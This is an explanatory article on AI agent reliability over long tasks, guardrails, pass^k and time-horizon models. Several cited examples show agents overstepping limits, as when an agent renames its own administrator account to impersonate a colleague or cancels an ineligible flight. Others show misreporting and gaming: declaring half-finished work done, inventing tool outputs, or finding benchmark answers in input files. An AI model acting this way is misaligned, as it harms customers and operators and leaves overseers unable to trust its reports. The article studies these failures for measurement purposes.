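# How reliable AI agents are on long tasks without runtime checks, and which guardrails help

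## What an AI agent does step by step, and what running it without checks means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking an action, observing the result, and then acting again. Firms use agents in customer support, healthcare and software development. A model that can handle almost any single question can still make mistakes over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from the goal. How often these mistakes lead to a bad outcome depends on the model and on whether software or a person can block its actions or reject its results.

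The model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent turns this text into actions. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a prompt. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model replies without a tool call.

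A step is one round of the loop (the model's reasoning, its action and the result it receives). A run is one attempt at a task from first step to last, and its full record is the trajectory. Sources differ on the word "turn". Anthropic's documentation for its agent software uses it to mean a single round, while Bolin uses it to mean everything between the user's request and the final message, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

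### One booking, from request to refund

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for agents, that includes a simulated airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends it. In this version, the airline's service agent has twelve tools, six that read the booking database and six that change it. A second language model plays the customer. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy. If a customer wants to cancel but has already flown any part of the trip, the agent cannot help and has to transfer the case to a person. Otherwise, a ticket qualifies for cancellation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling. Before changing anything in the database, the agent has to list the details and get an explicit yes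 from the customer.

Suppose a customer flew out on Monday on a business-class return ticket, and on Wednesday writes in to cancel it and get the money back. A correct run might go like this:

1. The agent asks for the customer's ID, the booking number and the reason, and the customer answers. (A message is an action too, and the answer is its result.)
2. The agent calls a lookup tool. The harness runs the query and returns the booking, with both flight dates, the cabin class and the payment method.
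3. The model compares the dates with the current time, finds that Monday's flight has left, and calls the tool that transfers the customer to a human.
4. The agent asks the customer to hold.

A wrong run can look much like a correct one for most of its steps. At step 3 the model notes the cabin class but overlooks the first date. Business tickets qualify for cancellation, so the agent lists the details, gets the customer's confirmation and calls the cancellation tool. The database changes, a refund to the customer's card begins, and the agent ends with a polite confirmation. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that an agent in this benchmark can cancel a flight the customer has already taken, because the rule against it exists only in the prompt.

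### Four things a developer can leave out

Limits on actions apply before an action takes effect. The harness can withhold the cancellation tool, or it can run a few lines of code before each call and refuse any that break a rule. Anthropic's software offers both, the second through "hooks", which are the developer's own code that runs at fixed points in the loop. The model receives the refusal as the result of its step and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

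Checks on results come later, after the agent has produced something. For example, a test suite can run against the agent's code, or a second model can compare the agent's draft reply with the booking record. The program, model or person that does the checking is called a verifier.

A developer can also set stopping rules, usually a cap on steps or spending. Without one, Anthropic's loop runs until the model ends it. A run that hits the step cap returns an error code and no final answer. A run can exceed the spending cap by the price of its last response and of any helper agents still working, because the harness can check costs only after a response arrives. Caps help against endless loops but not against other failures. The wrong airline run, for example, ends in a handful of steps, well within any cap a developer would choose.

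Human approval holds an action until a person agrees to it. The airline policy requires the customer to say yes, but the customer wants the refund and has no reason to object. The policy also relies on the model to ask, and the model may skip that step. Hong and colleagues therefore distinguish a confirmation that the model initiates from one that code requires before the cancellation tool will run. Only the second is a guardrail, meaning a limit or check that something outside the model enforces while the model runs.

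### Why "unchecked" comes in degrees

Strictly speaking, a run is unchecked if its rules exist only as instructions to the model and nothing else examines the model's actions or results. Few real systems lack checks entirely. Yao and colleagues put some of the airline's restrictions into code and left others to the agent. The code returns an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but it accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even if that number is wrong. The agent reaches the database through an interface called the API, and the later policy text on cancellations reads, "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". The policy then asks the agent to make sure that they are.

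That request is an instruction, so it makes a wrong cancellation less likely but doesn't prevent it. Instructions can also be lost over a long run. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Anthropic's harness replaces the older messages with a summary, which, according to the documentation, may leave out specific instructions from early on. This would not affect a date comparison written into the cancellation tool.

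Guardrails can differ from tool to tool within a single run. OpenAI's coding agent runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. Bolin notes that tools from outside providers do not run in that sandbox and have to enforce their own guardrails.

In other settings the surroundings supply a check that nobody set up for the agent. Anthropic's documentation walks through a run in which an agent has to repair a login module. It runs the project's tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests again and sees them pass. Programmers write such tests for their own use, yet here they work as a verifier, and one that does not depend on the model's opinion of its own edit. They are still not a guardrail. The agent chose to run them, and nothing in the loop would have blocked a cheerful final message sent straight after the edit. The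 airline agent lacks even this much, because the tool has no test for eligibility and an improper cancellation goes through like a proper one. So two agents with identical harness settings can differ a good deal in how unchecked they are, and a failure rate measured on code with tests says little about refunds. (Whether such feedback helps an agent recover from a mistake is a further question.)

### Fault, error and failure

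"The agent made a mistake" can refer to a misread date, a false statement in the prompt, or a refund that should not have been issued. Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes these. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

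In the airline run that went wrong, the fault is the model's misreading of the booking. It causes an error, the agent's false assumption that nobody has flown on this ticket. No one has lost anything yet. A failure occurs when a system doesn't do what someone relies on it to do. Here that happens when the cancellation goes through, even if the customer is pleased, because the airline relied on the system to refund only eligible tickets.

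One could equally call the missing date check in the cancellation tool the fault. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it causes no error, and this one could stay dormant through thousands of ordinary cancellations until a model misread a date. Which one we call the fault determines whether we repair the model or the tool.

Many errors never turn into failures. If the agent rereads the booking before it cancels, it corrects its false belief and sends the customer to a human, as the policy requires. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) traced 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on web and desktop tasks and found that the agent later corrected 725 of them without outside help. In one flight search, the agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It noticed the mistake at step 5, and by step 8 it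 had reopened the airline's site to resume the search. The 725 corrections are repairs of individual errors, and the agent did not necessarily finish the task after making them.

The terms also nest, so when the booking database goes down, that is a failure of the database and an external fault for the agent that depends on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this idea to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. It separates timing failures (the answer comes late or never) from content failures (the answer comes but is wrong or unusable). For the airline agent, a wrong departure date from the lookup tool would be much worse than a timeout, because a timeout is at least visible.

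A run can also end well without doing what the customer asked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes completing a task, completing it within the rules, and terminating safely, for instance by handing over to a person. The customer with the half-used ticket should get the handover, but a score that counted only cancelled tickets would treat that as a failure and a cancellation as a success.

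### What makes a run long

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. This is separate from how much text a model can take in at once, and from whether a system keeps any memory between steps. Wang and colleagues add that a run's length can be measured in several ways, including steps, tokens (the small units of text a model processes), clock time and changes to the outside world. In their example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 rounds that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the damage came from its two changes to the outside world, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

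By that measure, the airline run takes few steps and little time, and it makes one change that matters. Wang and colleagues mention two longer tests, a simulated vending business whose runs use more than 20 million tokens on simple decisions and a set of research tasks with time budgets of up to eight hours. Another measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes how demanding a task is, and the agent may take far more or less time to do it.

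Failures make runs longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. That averages four attempts per operation, about what one would expect if each attempt succeeded one time in four. So if failed runs are longer than successful ones, the extra length may be a cause of the failures or a result of them. Only the number of steps the task required, fixed before the run, can help distinguish the two.

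### Where the evidence comes from

Most measurements come from benchmarks, where agents attempt the same tasks under known conditions, usually with few guardrails. Researchers can repeat each task and count failures, but the counts need careful interpretation. Yao and colleagues score a run on the final state of the database and on whether the agent gave the customer the required information, so an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy and can still pass. Some failures are also not caused by the agent. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of conversations in the older retail tasks, and critical errors in 12%. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter at the model's provider had crashed the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer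 that no agent had produced.

Benchmarks are also mostly designed to be harmless. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs in detail, and none had altered a shared or third-party system. Such data can show how agents fail but very little about how much harm their failures cause.

Measuring a guardrail's effect requires running the same agent with and without it, as Hong and colleagues did on 50 airline tasks. In one condition, code refused any call that broke a checkable rule. In the other, the same code recorded the violation but let the call through. Nearly everything else was the same, so a difference in outcomes suggests that the guardrail caused it. However, 6 of the 16 guarded tools asked for extra information, such as the customer's ID, so the agents worked from slightly different tool descriptions. Samples also tend to be small, partly because one pass through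 a benchmark cost about $80. With the older GPT-4o model, the share of tasks solved rose from 36% to 48% under the guardrails, but on 50 tasks a gap of that size could still be chance (p = 0.18). The design also doesn't test rules that code cannot check.

Incidents involve real users and real consequences, which both kinds of test lack. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reconstructs 22 incidents in a single production system, each with its full chain of causes. In one, a logging bug saved a web error page into a cache (a temporary store of data). The model downstream wrote it up as an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the user received as a routine digest. Such a record proves that a system can fail in a particular way outside the laboratory, and often shows which missing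 check allowed the failure. It cannot give a failure rate, because nobody counted the runs that went well. The known incidents are also not a representative sample of all failures, because a failure is recorded only if somebody notices it.

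## Reliability as distinct from capability

Most agent benchmarks report pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves when it tries each one once. This is a reasonable way to measure capability, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would solve the same task again, which matters a lot to anyone who plans to run it every day.

Two agents can have the same pass@1 but differ in reliability. For example, one agent might always solve the same seven of ten tasks and always fail the other three, while another solves each task with probability 0.7. Both have a pass@1 of 0.7. If each agent tries every task eight times, the first succeeds on all eight attempts for seven of the ten tasks. The second has a probability of 0.7^8, or about 0.06, of succeeding on all eight attempts at a given task.

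That second figure is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. It is the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark averages these over its tasks. For the first agent, pass@8 and pass^8 are both 0.7. For the second, pass@8 is above 0.999 and pass^8 is 0.06, a gap that reflects how much its results vary from run to run.

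The right measure for an operator depends on what happens to failed attempts. If a test suite can pick the good attempt out of eight, the second agent is better. If every attempt takes effect, as a refund does, the first agent is better. It is also easier to manage, because once the operator knows which three tasks it fails, a person can take them over.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites the older GPT-4o model's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%. If the model had always failed the same tasks and passed the rest, its pass^8 would also have been 61%. If it had had a 61% chance of passing each task on every run, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Real agents fall between these extremes, so measuring pass^k requires repeated runs of each task and can't be done from an average pass@1 alone.

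Few benchmarks repeat each task enough times for a precise estimate. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs. Squaring 0.6 gives 0.36 for pass^2, but this method overestimates on average. The unbiased method counts pairs of runs. Both runs succeeded in three of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate is 0.3. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) quantifies the uncertainty in such estimates and separates variation between runs of one task from differences between tasks. Repeating an identical task is also a fairly lenient test. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, extends pass^k to "family pass^k", which also requires a model to solve closely related variants of the task.

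### The Princeton study

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents, because nobody can list the demands an agent will meet and it is unclear what counts as failure when an agent gets the right result by an unsafe route. They instead looked at what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries measure, and chose four dimensions of reliability with twelve metrics.

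| Dimension | Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | success or failure across runs of the same task |
| | Trajectory, distribution | how often each type of action occurs in two runs |
| | Trajectory, sequence | the order of the actions in two runs |
| | Resources | cost, time and calls across runs |
| Robustness | Fault | accuracy with and without injected tool errors |
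| | Environment | accuracy with and without changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | accuracy on reworded and original instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | stated confidence and the actual success rate at that confidence |
| | Discrimination | confidence on successes and confidence on failures |
| | Brier score | confidence and outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | tasks without a broken constraint and all tasks |
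| | Harm | severity of the worst violation, on tasks that had one |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures in five also give 1, because the outcome was the same every time. Each robustness metric is accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. The Brier metric is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

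The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier metric. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from this score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still look fine in an average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The benchmarks were the airline part of τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers either had GPT-4o reword the instructions, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, or injected faults such as timeouts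 into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers turned off the random sampling of words in models that allowed it, so these results may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the latest results on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. Average accuracy across the two ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A model's reliability can also differ between the benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on one and 0.89 on the other.

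The dimensions have also changed at different rates. Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench. Most models handle the injected faults well, but their robustness to rewording varies. Outcome consistency has improved little, and larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated or worsened, so a recent model may estimate its overall success rate well but fail to identify the tasks it got wrong.

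The study covers models only up to May 2026. According to the dashboard, Claude Opus 4.8 is missing. The study also lacks several newer models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which appear on the leaderboards in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the measured unreliability. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 and compared the results with those from the full set. On the clean tasks, accuracy rose for all agents, and predictability and safety rose for nearly all. Wrong answer keys lower measured predictability because an agent that solves a task and confidently says so looks overconfident when its answer is marked wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably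 improve, so the inconsistency seems to come from the agents, though 26 tasks is a small sample.

The researchers also corrected the preprint's formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so four successes in five counted the same as a near-even split. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave outcome consistency as 30% to 75%. With the formula corrected, the dashboard's averages run from 0.55 to 0.87. Princeton fixed the test software at the same time. Agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in an input file or on websites that host copies, and a missing software component had made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The trend is still slow after all these changes, but agents are more consistent than the first figures implied.

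How small the reliability gains look depends on what goes into the overall score. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so the more accurate agent is nearly always the more reliable one. But reliability covers a much narrower range, partly because weak agents already score high on it. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model solved 20.5% of the clean airline tasks but scored 0.74 for consistency and 0.98 for robustness. It fails many tasks the same way every time, and rewording the tasks hardly lowers its already low accuracy. An agent that went from always failing to always succeeding would gain nothing in outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that accuracy would not automatically raise them, but this makes "reliability has barely improved" a narrower claim than it sounds. An operator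 would probably learn more from pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

The predictability figures support the study's pessimism better. An agent that claimed complete confidence on every task would get a Brier metric equal to its accuracy. The dashboard's three most accurate agents solve 79.0%, 80.0% and 79.1% of tasks, and their Brier metrics are 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80. If they had stated 79% confidence on every task, they would have scored about 0.83, so their actual confidence was of little use for deciding which results a person should check.

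Evidence on the other side comes from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which compares a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, on root cause analysis, the work of finding out why a computer system broke down. Each model went through the same cases three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, depending on the method, while the share solved in some passes but not all fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share solved in all three passes therefore rose by at least 26 points. The stronger model mainly improved reliability, the reverse of the Princeton pattern. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of task, so it can't overturn a study of fifteen models, but it does rule out a general rule that consistency stays the same as capability grows. It also shows that a single pass can be a poor measure of performance, since the same coding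 agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three passes with Luna.

The distinction between reliability and capability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough. If pass@1 is 99%, pass^8 cannot be lower than 92%, however the failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that agents are far from that level on realistic tasks. For high-stakes autonomous work, they would want 99.9% to 99.999% before they stopped worrying about unpredictable failures. They also acknowledge that reliability may still be improving quickly, even if it is improving "slower than accuracy". A straight-line extension of the preprint's trend would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect the trend to stay linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, but their data do not test this judgement.

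For the models tested, the claim holds up reasonably well on open-ended tasks, specifically for getting the same outcome twice and identifying which outcomes are wrong. It is weaker for reliability in general.

### Different routes to the same result

Two of the twelve metrics lower an agent's score when its actions differ between runs, even if it gets the right answer. One compares the mix of actions in two runs. The other counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into the other's, then divides by the length of the longer list. Agents score much higher on the first. They tend to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

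Varying the route through a task may not be a form of unreliability. A coding agent may write the tests before the fix on one run and after it on the next, and no user would mind. Rabanser and colleagues agree that varied routes can be an advantage, since an agent with several strategies may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one, and they let users drop the two metrics that penalize this variation. Recalculating the dashboard's 15 overall scores without those metrics changes none of them by more than 0.02, so the main finding does not depend on counting harmless variation as a fault.

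The route an agent takes does matter when some routes break a rule or cost far more than others. An airline agent might change a booking correctly in five runs but skip the identity check in one. τ-bench would pass all five because it grades the final database. Rabanser and colleagues would count the skipped check under compliance, which seems right because the problem is the missing check, not the variation between runs. They measure cost separately. In their example, a data analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which makes budgeting very hard even if both answers are correct.

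*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) takes the stricter view that a system that retries tasks must repeat the same behaviour to count as correct. It also cites an earlier experiment in which agents answered questions by searching, and inconsistent behaviour predicted failure. Variation would therefore be a useful warning sign, but it may not cause the failures, because a hard question could easily produce both inconsistent searches and wrong answers.

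### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues varied task length systematically, which neither Princeton benchmark does. They built 396 tasks across three fields (software engineering, web research and document processing) and four duration classes, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, with 33 tasks in each combination. Ten open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. One harness was a plain loop, and the other added a notepad whose contents went back into the prompt at every step. On long tasks, the notepad made six of the ten models worse and clearly helped none.

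In the plain loop, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit, scoring each run by the weighted share of subtasks it completed. This score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Scores on short tasks did not reliably predict scores on longer ones. Llama 3.3 70B solved 74.7% of the shortest tasks and 54.5% of the longest, while Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the shortest and 34.3% of the longest.

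These results are weaker evidence about reliability, in the sense of pass^k, than the paper's title suggests. Khanal and colleagues define a curve of pass^k against duration, but their main tables give pass@1 and partial credit. A falling pass@1 could mean that agents became erratic on long tasks, or that they consistently failed more of them. The paper also compares the variance of results on long and short tasks, which more than doubles on long tasks for the four best models and shrinks for the weakest. Most of that follows from the averages, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result with pass rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. DeepSeek V3's average fell from 93.3% on the two shorter classes to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which by itself would multiply the variance by 2.2, compared with the 2.5 that the paper reports.

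Its measure of "meltdown" has a deeper problem. Khanal and colleagues define a meltdown as a run in which the agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool outputs. To detect one, they compute the entropy of the last five tool calls, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of those calls. Entropy is zero if all five calls went to one tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. They count a meltdown as starting when entropy passes 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps before. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although these two had the highest partial-credit scores. Most other models almost never did. Khanal and colleagues explain this by saying that strong models try elaborate strategies, which sometimes break down.

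A simpler explanation may well be that the measure picks up varied tool use, which one would expect more of from capable models. Among five calls, entropy passes 1.711 bits only if at least four different tools appear. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests can meet that condition while working sensibly. The measure also misses the loops that most people would call a meltdown, because an agent stuck repeating one command has an entropy of zero.

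The harness may account for some of the decline on long tasks. It stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens or made the same call three times within six steps, and long tasks are more likely to reach the token limit. Three attempts per task allow only a rough estimate of consistency. The models tested did not include the leading proprietary ones.

Another difficulty is that Khanal and colleagues sorted tasks by estimated human time, as time horizons do, rather than by the number of steps the agent took. Some document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that would take a person just as long needed 15 to 25. The line for document work may therefore be flat only because the agents' runs stayed short.

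## The argument that small error rates multiply over long tasks

The usual explanation for a decline on longer tasks, like the one Khanal and colleagues measured, is arithmetic. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of getting ten steps right in a row and a 37% chance of getting a hundred. The argument has four premises:

1. The task is a chain of n steps, and all of them must succeed.
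2. Each step succeeds with the same probability, p.
3. Steps fail independently of one another.
4. The agent never repairs a mistake.

If all four hold, the chance of completing all n steps of a task is p^n. An agent succeeds half the time when p^n = 0.5, so n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is 69 steps if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 693 at 99.9%.

The same formula also gives reason for optimism, though people usually cite these numbers as a warning. For small error rates, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Scores on a benchmark of short questions could therefore barely change while the tasks that agents can finish get ten times longer.

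How reassuring this is depends on the success rate someone needs. To complete 100-step tasks 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

### Independence and repair

If every step has to succeed and the agent repairs nothing, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting step 1 right, times the chance of getting step 2 right after a correct step 1, and so on. This follows from the rules of probability, even if the steps differ. Premises 2 and 3 add the assumption that all of these chances equal p. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. The formula assumes that this rate is constant, and most of the debate has been about whether it is.

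Independence matters a great deal. Suppose each of 50 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs. If the errors are independent, 61% of runs succeed. If they all fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because the model misread its instructions at the start, 99% succeed. If no run ever contains two errors, only 50% do. Step accuracy alone can't tell us where in this range an agent falls. (Errors in real runs do tend to come together, as the next section describes.)

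Premise 4 is false, since the agents that Duan and colleagues studied repaired 52% of their errors. But this may only change the value of p. The formula still works if p is the chance that a step leaves no lasting mistake, as long as the agent repairs late errors as often as early ones. For example, if an agent errs on 1% of steps and repairs 52% of those errors, it leaves a lasting mistake on about 0.48% of steps, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 143.

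A useful measure of a task's length has to reflect how much difficult work the task contains, not just how many steps it has. In the airline run, nearly all the risk lay in comparing the flight dates, and almost none in asking the customer to hold. Ten more messages like that would make the run longer but not much riskier.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by the time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.) An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results,

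success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The name of this curve is log-logistic. The agents themselves are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

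It matters whether a task's answers can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the same update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Individual horizons are uncertain, especially long ones. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on that suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's estimates of how long people take add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon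 trend* that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

### A half-life for agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour one by simply carrying on? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it faces a constant hazard rate per minute of human work. This is p^n again, with human minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope:

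success rate = 0.5^(t/h).

The horizon for any success rate q is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(q)/ln(0.5). This is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon for 80% success, 1/7 for 90%, 1/70 for 99% and 1/700 for 99.9%. Each additional nine in the success rate shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

Ord also turned these ratios into waiting times. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about two more years. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives just under two years for 99% and about one year for each further nine. Even if the half-life model is right, whether agents will soon be reliable on long tasks depends heavily on how long the current pace lasts.

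Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

That inference is less well supported than the fit. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, proposes a model that explains the data about as well without a chain of steps. Bradley–Terry scores, which are closely related to chess ratings, rate players so that one with score a beats one with score b with probability a/(a + b). If the agent is a player with score h and the task is an opponent with score t, the agent's success rate is h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. This model treats a longer task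 as a stronger opponent, so it doesn't need to multiply error rates over steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and the half-life model predicts 19. Ord considers this difference to be within the margin of error. That seems fair for one noisy measurement, but it also means the data can't support the half-life model over the Bradley–Terry model.

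Each minute of the time a human needs for a task may not add the same risk either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Under a constant hazard rate, a 30-minute task should carry fifteen times the accumulated risk of a 2-minute one. The half-life model therefore looks doubtful for short tasks, where people who want high reliability would need it most.

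### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

A Weibull curve adds one parameter to let the hazard rate change during a task. The success rate is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k the shape. If k = 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail at any given moment. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises.

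Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in early 2026 and found k below 1 for every model. Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because of these results, explaining why in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that February. For agents, k clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but the rates fell at much the same pace as in older models. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

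METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The choice between them matters little near a 50% success rate but a great deal at high success rates. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, using k = 0.6 for the Weibull and β = 1 for the log-logistic, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
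|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 84 seconds |
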